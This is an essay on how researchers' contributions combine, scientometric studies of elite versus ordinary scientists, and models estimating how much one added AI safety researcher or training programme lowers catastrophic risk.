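Some problems need only one good answer. When a laboratory screens thousands of compounds for a new antibiotic, patients benefit from the best one, and the failures make no difference to them. This is a strong-link problem, meaning that the outcome depends on the best contributions and hardly on the ordinary ones. The rule is:

R = c × (the largest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

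Some people think that science as a whole works this way. In the long run, they argue, scientists keep the theories that explain the most and forget the rest, so a bad paper does little harm and a great one does a lot of good. They conclude that funders should worry less about keeping out weak researchers than about missing exceptional ones, especially since referees who reject bad proposals also tend to reject unusual ones. Critics reply that people act on research long before this sorting is done. Doctors prescribe drugs based on ordinary studies, so the quality of those studies matters. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism did serious harm even though other scientists refuted it.

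If the rule does hold, the value of a larger field depends on how much its best member improves. The chance that all n researchers fall below a point z standard deviations above the centre of the distribution is Φ(z)ⁿ. The typical best researcher is at the point where that chance is one half, so:

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/n)

This gives a z of 3.20 for 1,000 researchers and 3.39 for 2,000. With σ = 1.28, the typical best researcher produces about 60 times the median in the smaller field and 77 times in the larger one. Doubling the field raises the typical best researcher's output by about 28 per cent. If the first thousand researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, the second thousand add only 0.28 of a point.

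The increase depends heavily on the shape of the tail. With σ = 0.42, the spread that forecasters assume for research taste, doubling the field raises the typical best by about 9 per cent. With a power law in which the top tenth produce half of the output, the increase is 62 per cent.

A random recruit to the field of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being its best researcher, because all 1,001 people are equally likely to be. The recruit adds value only by being the best. On average, adding the recruit raises the best output by about 0.037 per cent, which makes a year of the recruit's work worth 0.37 in a million. A recruit whose output is certain to be at the median adds practically nothing, since the recruit would matter only if all 1,000 existing researchers were below the median.

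Nobody can predict a recruit's output with certainty. If an observer can predict a quarter of the variance in log output, someone who looks like a median researcher still has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming the best, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random recruit. The eventual best researcher would come from the most promising-looking tenth of recruits about 65 per cent of the time, so a funder who supported only that tenth would miss the best researcher about a third of the time.

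If the best researcher left, the second-best would take over, typically with about three-quarters as much output. The field would lose roughly 23 per cent of its one-percentage-point effect, or about 230 in a million for each year the best researcher had worked. If contributions added up, each of those years would be worth about 26 in a million.

Ordinary researchers lose most of their value well before the rule reaches this extreme. If the field's effect is the square root of the sum of everyone's squared outputs, someone with ten times the output counts a hundred times as much inside the sum. A random recruit is then worth 0.5 in a million, and a recruit at the median is worth about 0.02 in a million.

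### Every step must succeed

Excellent work in one place can't always make up for poor work in another. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this idea and named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A product requires n tasks, and each worker has a skill q, the expected fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output is:

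E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is capital, a is a constant that sets how strongly capital affects output, and B is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly with one unit of capital. Because workers' skills are multiplied together, a firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

The rule makes no sense for the whole invented field. If all 1,000 researchers had to succeed and each did so 99 per cent of the time, the field would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. The rule makes more sense for teams. Suppose the field consists of 100 teams of ten, each researcher handles one step, everyone's q is 0.9, and the teams' effects add together. A team then succeeds 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and its expected contribution over ten years is a hundredth of a percentage point.

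An eleventh member of a fully staffed team adds nothing. Ten recruits who form a new team are worth one in a million each per year, the same as the average. If a perfect researcher replaces one of the ten, the team's chance of success rises by a ninth, which is worth 1.1 in a million a year. If the replacement has a q of 0.45, the team's chance of success halves, which loses 5 in a million a year. Under this rule, weak researchers can reduce a team's value far more than exceptional ones can increase it, because no probability can exceed 1.

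| Rule | Effect of doubling the field | Random recruit's year (in a million) | Median recruit's year (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 100% more | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Only the best result counts | 28% more | 0.37 | Almost 0 |
| Every step must succeed, in teams of ten | 100% more | 1.0 in a complete new team, 0 in a full one | The same, since everyone has equal skill |

Kremer also showed that firms in such an economy would hire workers of similar skill, because a reliable colleague is worth most to people who are reliable themselves. If ten researchers with a q of 0.99 form one team and ten with a q of 0.9 form another, the average chance of success is 63 per cent, compared with 56 per cent if each team has five of each. Members of the better team would appear 2.6 times as productive as members of the other, although they are only 10 per cent more reliable. Part of the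 skew in publication records could arise this way.

In a variant of the model, workers do the tasks in order and can reject a defective item before wasting more work on it. The most skilled workers therefore do the last tasks, where a mistake destroys the most value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands.

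### Which rule fits which safety work

New methods come closest to the best-result rule. If someone finds a reliable way to detect when an AI system is lying, other laboratories can copy it, and they have little use for the tenth-best method. But a single method rarely covers every way a system might go wrong, so the field needs the best method for each of several problems. Someone also has to make the method work in a real product, and that work is closer to a chain of steps.

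To catch an AI agent misbehaving and stop it, a company has to record what the agent does, flag suspicious actions, have someone read the flagged cases, and be able to stop the agent. Monitoring fails if any of these steps fails, so if each works 90 per cent of the time, monitoring works 66 per cent of the time. If people read the flagged cases properly only 30 per cent of the time, monitoring works 22 per cent of the time. A brilliant researcher who makes the flagging perfect raises that to only 24 per cent, while an ordinary employee who doubles the share of cases that people read properly raises it to 44 per cent.

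At a single step, having more researchers can make up for lower-quality work if their mistakes are independent. Two detectors that each catch 90 per cent of cases together catch 99 per cent if their misses are independent. But two detectors trained on the same data would probably miss many of the same cases, so the gain would be smaller.

Testers' contributions to evaluations, the tests that show whether a system has dangerous abilities, combine in more than one way. The result for any one ability depends on the best attempt. If one tester gets a system to design a working cyberattack, the system has that ability even if a hundred attempts by other testers failed. The value of the evaluations as a whole also depends on how many dangerous abilities they cover. If a company tests thoroughly for hacking and not at all for help with biological weapons, a competent tester who closes that gap may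 be worth more than another expert on hacking.

Contributions to replication, in which researchers repeat earlier experiments to check the results, are mostly additive. The work requires more care than originality, and two people can check about twice as many results as one. Replication also helps a field identify its best method. The field benefits only from the method it adopts, and without replication it may choose one that got lucky results over a better one.

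More than one of these rules probably applies to most projects. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, which models why some countries are so much richer than others, includes both weak links and superstar effects. A plan for AI safety might similarly depend on one excellent idea and on dozens of people who carry it out without a serious mistake. Applying the best-result rule to the whole field will undervalue those people.

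### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis and have tested it by looking at whose work scientists cite. In the best-known test, *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole examined the references in the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists. About 60 per cent of the citations went to physicists at nine leading departments, which employed 21 per cent of the profession. Physicists with at least one award made up 26 per cent of the profession and received 70 per cent of the citations. Papers of little influence also cited eminent physicists disproportionately.

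The Coles concluded that relatively few physicists produce the work that later discoveries depend on, and suggested that physics might advance as fast with far fewer people. Important papers also cite some work by less distinguished physicists, but the Coles argued that many other people could have done that work, whereas few could have replaced a leading theorist.

MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, objected that reference lists are incomplete. A scientist may cite the paper that reported a result but not the ten papers it depended on, so citations understate the contributions of less famous people. Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin had suggested in 1976 that luck might explain much of the inequality in citations. If chance makes some scientists famous out of many similar ones, citations will concentrate on them even though others could have done the work.

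Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, using about 870,000 papers from 2003 and their 9.8 million references to papers published since 1996. They grouped both sets by citation count. In all four broad areas of science, the most-cited papers referred to other highly cited papers more often than less-cited papers did. If Ortega were right, both groups should have relied equally on work of medium impact. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

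They also considered whether authors cite famous papers out of habit. When they kept only references to papers from the previous year, too recent for authors to know how famous they would become, the pattern hardly changed. They concluded that concentrating money on elite scientists could make sense, especially in the life and health sciences. But they acknowledged that many of the papers cited in top work had only medium impact, and that nobody knows whether the top work would have been possible without them.

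Neither test can show which combination rule applies, because both show that useful work is unequally distributed, which is compatible with all three rules. Even if contributions simply add up, when σ is 1.28 the top 1 per cent of researchers produce 15 per cent of the output, and anyone choosing useful work to cite will choose theirs disproportionately often. Finding out whether ordinary researchers matter would require removing some of them and seeing what happened.

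American physics provided something close to that experiment, because departments hired many assistant professors in the 1960s and far fewer in the 1970s. In 1985 Stephen Cole and G. S. Meyer examined those hired between 1963 and 1975, counting citations in two leading journals. The proportion who later did cited work hardly changed as hiring rose and fell, so hiring more people produced more good physicists. This result led Cole to abandon his earlier suggestion that physics could shrink without slowing down.

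The result suggests that the departments' extra recruits were roughly random draws from the same distribution as their other recruits, rather than weaker candidates. Of those hired between 1963 and 1965, 45 per cent received no citations in 11 years. If the departments could have identified these people in advance, they could have hired fewer people without losing much cited work.

### What stars do to the people around them

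All three rules treat each person's output as fixed, but researchers also affect one another's work. The clearest evidence comes from economists' studies of what happened after eminent scientists died. A sudden death is close to a natural experiment because it is unrelated to how well the scientist's colleagues' research is going.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and 5,267 faculty members who had co-authored papers with them. They matched nearly all of these collaborators to similar scientists whose own star co-authors were still alive. To account for quality, they weighted each paper by how often scientists cite its journal. After a star died, collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to the matched scientists. The lower figure excludes papers written with the star. The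 loss grew over several years, and the collaborators' output never recovered.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the cause. Collaborators of stars with connections to grant committees did not lose more than others, which is evidence against the idea that stars mainly help people get money. Working at the same institution made no difference either. The loss depended most on how close a collaborator's research was to the star's. The estimates imply a fall of about 17 per cent for the closest quarter, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the rest, which suggests that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

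Each star had 47 collaborators on average, so even the lower figure of about 5 per cent equals losing the yearly output of two or three average collaborators. A count of the star's own papers doesn't include that loss, so the skew in publications may understate what the best people contribute, although they also draw on the time of students and colleagues.

Stars may hold other people back as well. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star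 published 8.6 per cent more. The total, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5 per cent, which could be chance.

The fall among collaborators is larger than in the earlier study, probably because this study counts only papers in the star's subfield, and some collaborators moved to other topics. The newcomers came mainly from outside the subfield and mostly did not cite the star's work. They also wrote a disproportionate number of important papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers did not change significantly.

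How much a field loses when a star dies therefore depends on how contributions combine. If they add up, the field loses the star's own work, and the other researchers' total hardly changes. If only the best results count, the new top papers could make up for much of the loss, but the study does not show how many top papers the star and the collaborators would have written if the star had lived.

Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a living star, and the economists found little sign that these stars kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

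These results come from the life sciences, where many laboratories work in small, fairly separate subfields, and the economists warn against applying them elsewhere. AI safety is also much younger, and the death of a star in an established subfield is different from the arrival of a new one. The evidence suggests that one more exceptional researcher can raise the output of close colleagues and discourage people with different ideas, but nobody has measured the net effect in safety research.

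### Whether ordinary researchers can slow a field

Some people who write about AI safety argue that ordinary researchers can hold a field back. According to this argument, known as the median researcher problem, researchers near the median mostly determine which ideas spread, because they make up most of the people who read, cite, review and teach. If they can't tell good work from bad, bad ideas will spread even though the best researchers know better.

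Some conclude that a small community with unusually capable members can outperform a whole discipline. The usual example is psychology, where many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the experiments. The statistician Theodore Sterling warned in 1959 that journals published mostly positive results, which could let false findings build up, but the field kept publishing the same way for decades.

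Critics have raised several objections:

- Median researchers may be able to recognise good work without being able to produce it. An engineer can see that a colleague's machine works.
- Influence is unequal too. A laboratory head or journal editor affects what spreads far more than a typical researcher does.
- Many psychologists knew that their methods were weak but needed publications to keep their jobs. Better researchers would have faced the same pressure.
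- A field with a weaker median probably has weaker top researchers as well, so its failures do not show which group was responsible.
- A small community has a median of its own, and its members may be more prone to agree with one another.

The argument depends on whether ordinary researchers judge ideas better than chance. If they do, adding more of them improves the field's collective judgement; if they do worse than chance, adding more makes it worse. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 shows why. Suppose a field chooses between two methods by majority, and its members judge independently. If each has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better method, 101 researchers choose correctly 84 per cent of the time, and 1,001 almost always do. If each has a 45 per cent chance, 101 researchers choose correctly only 16 per cent of the time, and 1,001 almost never do.

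Real researchers copy one another, so a thousand of them may provide only a few independent judgements. In engineering, tests quickly reveal which method works, which pushes individual judgement above chance. Safety researchers often have no such test, and their initial disagreement over the proposals in the *TASTE* benchmark suggests that individual judgements are weak. The benchmark cannot show whether those judgements are better than chance, because its only standard of a good proposal was the judges' agreement.

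Growth may also slow a field's progress. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a subject grew, citations concentrated on papers that were already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations at about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent at 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to join it.

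Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers rely on well-known ones. This makes it harder for new ideas to gain attention, even if a larger field produces more good ideas. However, researchers in a mature subject may cite the same papers every year because those papers are still the best.

AI safety is far smaller than the subjects in which Chu and Evans found the strongest effect. The 2026 meetings of ICLR and ICML included fewer than 1,000 papers that a language model classed as safety research, so adding a few hundred researchers is unlikely to produce so many safety papers that good ones go unnoticed. But safety papers share conferences, reviewers and readers with the rest of machine learning, so they also compete for attention with tens of thousands of papers on other subjects.

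## Estimating the risk reduction from one added researcher

The per-researcher risk-reduction factor describes the average year of work in a field. To find out what one particular recruit would add, an estimator has to correct it in several steps:

1. Measure the field's total effect and total effort in consistent units, and divide.
2. Replace the average effect with the marginal effect.
3. Multiply by the recruit's relative productivity, which is their expected output divided by the field's mean.
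4. Adjust for seniority, since beginners usually produce less.
5. Subtract what someone else would have achieved in the same post.
6. Allow for the chance that the work does harm.

Risk reduction per career is easy to confuse with risk reduction per year. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post with three simple models, supposes that the 350 people in the field lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This averages 286 in a million per person over a whole career, or 29 in a million per researcher-year if a career lasts ten years.

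### Average and marginal effect

The student paper *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* found only one earlier estimate, made by Jordan Taylor in 2022. Taylor assumed that if AI systems were on course to pursue goals that people did not intend, safety researchers would have a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster. Taylor then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each one's share would be 1 in 10,000.

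A reply on the forum pointed out that this is the average effect. A field of 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so a newcomer would add less than the average.

Taylor accepted the point and added a correction factor that makes the effect of each additional person shrink exponentially as the field grows. The user sets the rate by guessing how much of the total effect would be lost if the field were half the size. For example, if half the researchers would achieve 70 per cent of the effect, an additional researcher contributes 0.38 times as much as the average researcher.

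The reply had proposed a different model, in which each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. It suggested 5 to 10 per cent. If d is that fraction, and effort grows from E₀ to E, then:

risk at E = risk at E₀ × (1 − d)^(log₂(E ÷ E₀))

One more researcher-year is a tiny part of a doubling, so for small d:

relative risk reduction from one more year ≈ 1.44 × d ÷ E

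Suppose d is 5 per cent and the field's effort grows from 100 to 15,000 researcher-years, which is 7.2 doublings. The risk falls by 31 per cent, an average of 21 millionths of the original risk per researcher-year. The last researcher-year removes only 3.4 millionths. If the same model starts at 1,000 researcher-years, the average is 13 millionths and the last researcher-year removes 4.0 millionths. The average therefore depends heavily on the starting level of effort, which can't be zero because doubling zero gives zero.

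The first model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also has returns that rise with the logarithm of the field's size. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and estimates that one more career would lower it by 49 in a million. By the same curve, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 points, an average of about 290 in a million each, six times the estimate for one more career.

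One objection to all such curves is that nobody knows their shape. Another commenter on Taylor's estimate argued that returns could increase for a while, because a brilliant researcher might need an organisation around them to solve the problem. The people who fill out that organisation would then be worth more than the smooth curve implies.

### The 2026 calculator

The student used the doubling model with d at 5 per cent and a field total of roughly 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years (years weighted by the researcher's productivity). An average year then reduces the risk by a fraction of 1.44 × 0.05 ÷ 15,000, or about 5 in a million.

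The calculator covers a recruit who graduates in May 2029 and works until AI can do the research itself, which the student expects around 2033. That leaves 3.6 years. The student counts each of the first two years as 0.30 of an average year and each of the next two as 0.70, so the 3.6 years come to 1.72 average years. The student assumes that 30 per cent of this work would not have happened without the recruit.

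| Step | Calculation | Result (in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| One average year, as a fraction of the risk | 1.44 × 0.05 ÷ 15,000 | 4.8 |
| The recruit's 3.6 years | × 1.72 | 8.3 |
| The share that would not have happened anyway | × 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Absolute reduction if the risk is 0.75 per cent | × 0.0075 | 0.019 |
| Absolute reduction if the risk is 25 per cent | × 0.25 | 0.62 |

The table has two absolute figures because the student made a mistake about the calculator's default risk. The default was 0.75 per cent, which the student attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25 per cent. The student could not remember where 0.75 had come from, thought it had probably gone unchecked during an AI-assisted search for sources, and warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong too. The student now endorses the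 post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The published result also doesn't follow from the published inputs. The student puts about 90 billion people at stake, counting future generations, so a risk reduction of 0.019 in a million saves about 1,700 lives in expectation. The student assumes that GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000, which values those lives at $6.7 million, about half of the published $13.6 million. In a reply to a comment, the student mentions 7 per cent per doubling instead of 5, which would close only part of the gap. The headline figure of about $5 million a year should probably be nearer $2.5 million on the stated assumptions, and far higher with Samotsvety's actual estimate.

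### From Norwegian professors to a first safety job

The seniority multipliers come from Kyvik's study of tenured Norwegian academics, in which the less productive half wrote about 15 per cent of the output. Academics in that half therefore produced, on average, about 0.30 times the overall mean, and the student assumes that beginners belong in this group. The 0.70 multiplier is roughly the median academic's output relative to the mean.

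But Kyvik studied tenured staff, so the lower half of his sample consists of established academics who wrote little, not doctoral students. The 0.30 measures differences between people at similar career stages, but the student uses it for the difference between stages.

Better evidence for that step also comes from Norway. Aksnes, Rorstad and colleagues (2011), in *Age and scientific performance*, studied 11,519 university researchers who published at least once between 2005 and 2008. They divided each publication among its authors and counted a book as five articles. Scientific staff in their early thirties produced 1.2 article equivalents a year, and those aged 55 to 64 produced 3.8. A later study of about 12,400 researchers, described in Kifinfo's *The higher the position, the more publications for both genders*, found that professors publish three times as much as doctoral fellows and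 that associate professors publish 20 to 30 per cent less than professors.

A beginner's output is thus about a third of a senior researcher's, close to the student's 0.30. But the calculator uses output as a fraction of the field's average, and beginners pull that average down. If half the people in a field are beginners who each produce a third as much as the others, the average is two-thirds of a senior researcher's output and a beginner produces half the average. Beginners probably make up at least half of the AI safety field, since its technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025.

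The beginners' papers don't seem to be worse. Aksnes and colleagues found that the typical researcher's papers were cited slightly less with age, and clearly less after 60. (Many of the younger researchers' papers had older co-authors, so this is weak evidence about what the beginners themselves contributed.)

The student's later multipliers look too low for a different reason. They never rise above 0.80, which implies that the recruit's ability is below average for an entire career. If we know nothing about the recruit, the expected value after the first few years should be at least 1. With 0.5 for the first two years and 1 afterwards, the 3.6 years count as 2.6 instead of 1.72, which raises the estimate by half.

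Seniority also leaves most of the skew in productivity unexplained. In *Publication rate expressed by age, gender and academic position* (2015), as described by Kifinfo, age, gender and position together explained only 13.5 to 19 per cent of the variance in researchers' output. Two beginners can easily differ more from each other than the average beginner differs from the average professor, so an estimator who knows something about the recruit should also adjust for their productivity relative to others at the same career stage.

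### What a replacement would have done

If a recruit turns down a post, the organisation usually hires somebody else, so the recruit contributes only the difference between the two. But the replacement may have given up another safety job, which a third person then fills, and so on until somebody enters the field who would otherwise have missed out. When the number of posts is fixed, the recruit should therefore be compared with the best person left out of the field rather than the runner-up for the same job.

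The student's 30 per cent is a judgement, but a calculation with the log-normal field gives nearly the same number. Suppose applicants' log output has a standard deviation of 1.28, and a panel that can predict a quarter of the variance in log output hires the top tenth. Its hires are expected to produce 2.6 times the average applicant's output, and the best rejected applicant 1.85 times. The average hire therefore adds 0.75 times the average applicant's output, or 29 per cent of what they produce.

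The figure varies a lot between hires. The weakest person hired adds almost nothing, because the best person turned away would have done about as well. Someone who barely makes the top 1 per cent of applicants adds 49 per cent of their output. Replacement therefore widens the gap between a typical recruit and an outstanding one, even if the panel's predictions are poor.

The student cites one piece of evidence that recruits are not wholly replaceable. MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, reports that its applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in safety research grows only 1.25-fold. This seems to suggest that recruits are becoming easier to replace, because each post has more good candidates when applicants increase faster than jobs. However, the student's 30 per cent would be too low for an organisation that has money to spare and hires everyone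 above a certain standard, because a recruit there takes nobody's place.

### Work that does harm

The published calculator has no setting for research that raises the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* that the whole difficulty lies in making the effect positive. He thinks even worthless work does harm by distracting people, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thinks much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

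As a simple repair, the student suggested assuming a 90 per cent chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 10 per cent, which lowers the expected cut from 10 per cent to 8. A third commenter pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which a small project on AI misalignment by default has no effect 96.4 per cent of the time and a good effect in 70 per cent of the remaining cases. If the good and bad effects were equally large, the bad ones would cancel 43 per cent of the gain.

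Dickens doubted that a better input would help much. He would advise people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why earlier safety work did harm and how they will avoid it. That would be a reason to let the chance of harm, like productivity, vary between recruits. A well-known researcher's mistakes also spread further than a beginner's, so harm may be as unequally distributed as useful results.

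### The sequence in numbers, and four mistakes

In the invented field, 10,000 researcher-years lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The table applies the remaining steps to a recruit who looks typical after a few papers. It assumes that every doubling between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years lowered the risk by the same amount, and that the recruit's work has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm equal to the good it would otherwise do.

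| Step | Multiplier | Value of one year (in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | – | 1.00 |
| Marginal effect | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Relative productivity, for someone who looks typical | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| First two years of a career | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Share a replacement would not have achieved | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| Chance of harm | 0.8 | 0.021 |

The added researcher's year is worth nearly 50 times less than the average researcher-year. The adjustment for relative productivity is one of the smallest adjustments, but it is easy to get wrong.

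The mean is too high an estimate for a researcher known to be typical. After a decade of results, an estimator might predict half of the variance in researchers' log output. If a researcher's record is ordinary, their expected value is 0.66 times the mean, so the mean overstates it by about half.

**Using the median for someone unknown.** Taylor avoided this mistake by making the estimate for a randomly chosen researcher, but a reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* could easily make it. The post's second model assumes that 10 per cent of people have 90 per cent of the impact, and gives a risk reduction of 31 in a million for the median career and 286 in a million for the average one. A student who picks the median row out of modesty lowers the estimate ninefold. The gap is this large because the model assumes far more concentration than any of the studies of papers or citations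 above found. The model also starts from the field's average effect. Scaling it to the 49 in a million from the post's other model would give the median career about 5 in a million.

The calculator's 0.30 and 0.70 already reflect the skew among Norwegian academics. Multiplying the recruit's 1.72 years by 0.44 because the recruit is "only a median researcher" discounts for the skew twice and cuts the total to 0.76. The reverse mistake is to weight the recruit's years but not the field's. A field of 1,100 people growing by 21 per cent a year works about 16,000 unweighted researcher-years in seven years, so the student's 15,000 may not be adjusted for quality. If the field's years should have an average weight of 0.7, the total would be 10,500 and each of the recruit's years would be worth 43 per cent more.

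Treating later entrants as equal to the people already in a field can overstate what they add. Suppose the more promising half of a pool of 2,000 people joined first, and that promise predicts a quarter of the variance in log output. With σ at 1.28, the second half would produce on average 0.35 times as much as the first. If people joined in random order, the two halves would have the same expected output. Hiring in American physics in the 1960s and 1970s looked more like the random case. A young field might differ from physics in either direction, because its first members were unusually committed but its later ones can expect better pay and training.

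### Whether the correction for skew matters

For a researcher known to be at the median, the skew correction is about 0.9 if researchers' productivity varies as little as forecasters of AI progress think their research taste does, and about 0.4 if the top tenth produce half the output. The other inputs are much less certain.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's output as a share of the mean | 0.44 | 0.92 | 2 |
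| Relative risk reduction per doubling of effort | 3% | 10% | 3 |
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.38% | 25% | 66 |
| Expected effect of the whole field | 0.01% | 2.5% | 250 |

A group of skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave the lowest probability in the table. Their estimate covers only human extinction by 2100, which explains some of the difference from Samotsvety's. The last row comes from *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*. In its pessimistic case, 20 years of research has a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 per cent. In its middle case, five years of research has a 50 per cent chance of cutting it by 5 per cent.

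Some people conclude that the skew can be ignored. The student behind the calculator recommended acting only on differences of about fivefold or more when comparing careers, and none of the table's corrections for being a median researcher comes close to that. Taylor found that safety work looked extremely valuable unless someone held several pessimistic beliefs with great confidence, and halving the estimate would not change this. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* distrusted such estimates altogether, because even those for global health charities are shaky, and those charities find out much sooner whether their work succeeds.

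Others think the skew should change how people make funding and career decisions. A second commenter on the same post argued that most papers have little value because a few receive nearly all the citations, and that grant-makers should rely on their judgement of which research matters instead of multiplying averages. Someone replying to Taylor argued that a handful of people will do most of the useful work and that candidates can reasonably guess whether they will be among them. On this view, a person's chance of being one of the best could matter more to a career choice than the size of the problem or the number of people already working on it.

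Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the decision. Someone choosing between safety research and an unrelated cause has to estimate the total effect, and a 66-fold or 250-fold error in that estimate matters far more than a factor of two. When both options reduce the same risk, the total effect cancels out, and the skew accounts for much of what remains.

In the forum thread *The contribution of average direct worker in AI risks may be*, a user asked how an average worker on AI risk compares with a dentist who donates an extra $80,000 a year. If the donation goes to AI safety and a researcher-year costs $200,000, it pays for 0.4 of an average researcher-year. A researcher who is certain to be at the median of the more unequal field is worth 0.44, and one who merely looks typical is worth 0.81. So the worker's contribution is not negligible, and doing the research seems to be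 the better choice. But if a replacement would have achieved 70 per cent of what the worker does, the 0.81 falls to 0.24 and the donation is worth more, as long as the recipient organisation can find somebody to hire.

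## Valuing training programmes that mostly add typical researchers

Instead of paying a researcher directly, a donor can pay for a programme that trains new ones. Funders usually value such a programme by counting heads, as in the estimate for BlueDot's courses:

risk reduction = people placed × share who would otherwise have stayed out × years in the field × risk-reduction factor

For example, the research fellowship MATS reported in its call for summer 2026 that 446 fellows had taken part and that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which is roughly 357 people. Over five years each, they would work about 1,800 researcher-years. If each researcher-year lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, an invented figure, their work lowers it by 0.18 percentage points. If only one in ten of them would have stayed out of the field without MATS, the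 programme's own effect is 0.018 points.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to improve on counting heads in 2023. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, at the peak of their career. The scientist studies adversarial robustness, meaning how to stop AI systems from failing on inputs designed to fool them. Any other year of research gets a weight for each way in which it differs:

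QARYs per participant = type × ability × the sum over a career of (research time × relevance × productivity relative to peak × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A professor's year counts as ten scientist-years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year as a tenth of one. Relevance is 10 for research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and 0 for work with no bearing on safety. Each year of delay reduces the value by 20 per cent, because the Center thought that early work on a neglected topic attracts more people to it.

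The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, in which case the programme shifts their 58-year career from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness. The programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. More realistic inputs change such figures greatly. The estimate for the Atlas Fellowship, which taught high-school students, fell from 340 QARYs per million dollars to 4.7 when the Center allowed for the time discount, slow starts and people leaving AI.

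| Programme (2023 estimates) | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| One doctoral student, funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One scientist, funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
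| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

The Center described most of the inputs as first-pass guesses, so the table records what its staff believed in 2023. The skew enters through the scientist, whose year is worth 84 QARYs because the Center assumed ten times the average ability and a topic with ten times the relevance. It gave the undergraduates and high-school students an ability of about 1. A scientist of average ability would produce 8.4 QARYs in the year, or 17 per million dollars. The student group would then be eight times as cost-effective as funding the scientist, instead of slightly less cost-effective.

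The Center treated the students as nearly equal because, it said, nobody can judge researchers' ability nearly as confidently before they have publication records. It said ability might reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude once those records exist. This difference between predicted and realised output justifies similar weights for the students, but it also makes the scientist's weight of 10 hard to reach.

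Other inputs matter more when the programmes produce research at different times. The Center would give up one research year today only for six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, because researchers need more advanced AI systems to study, would accept 0.23 of a research year eight years from now, a 26-fold difference. The Center also thought that plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's value a thousandfold.

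### Counting the people a programme changed

Most evaluators try to estimate something simpler, which is how many people entered the field because of a programme. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, did this in January 2024 for AI Safety Camp, where beginners work in teams on a research project for a few weeks. The camp's organisers paid for the assessment, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp.

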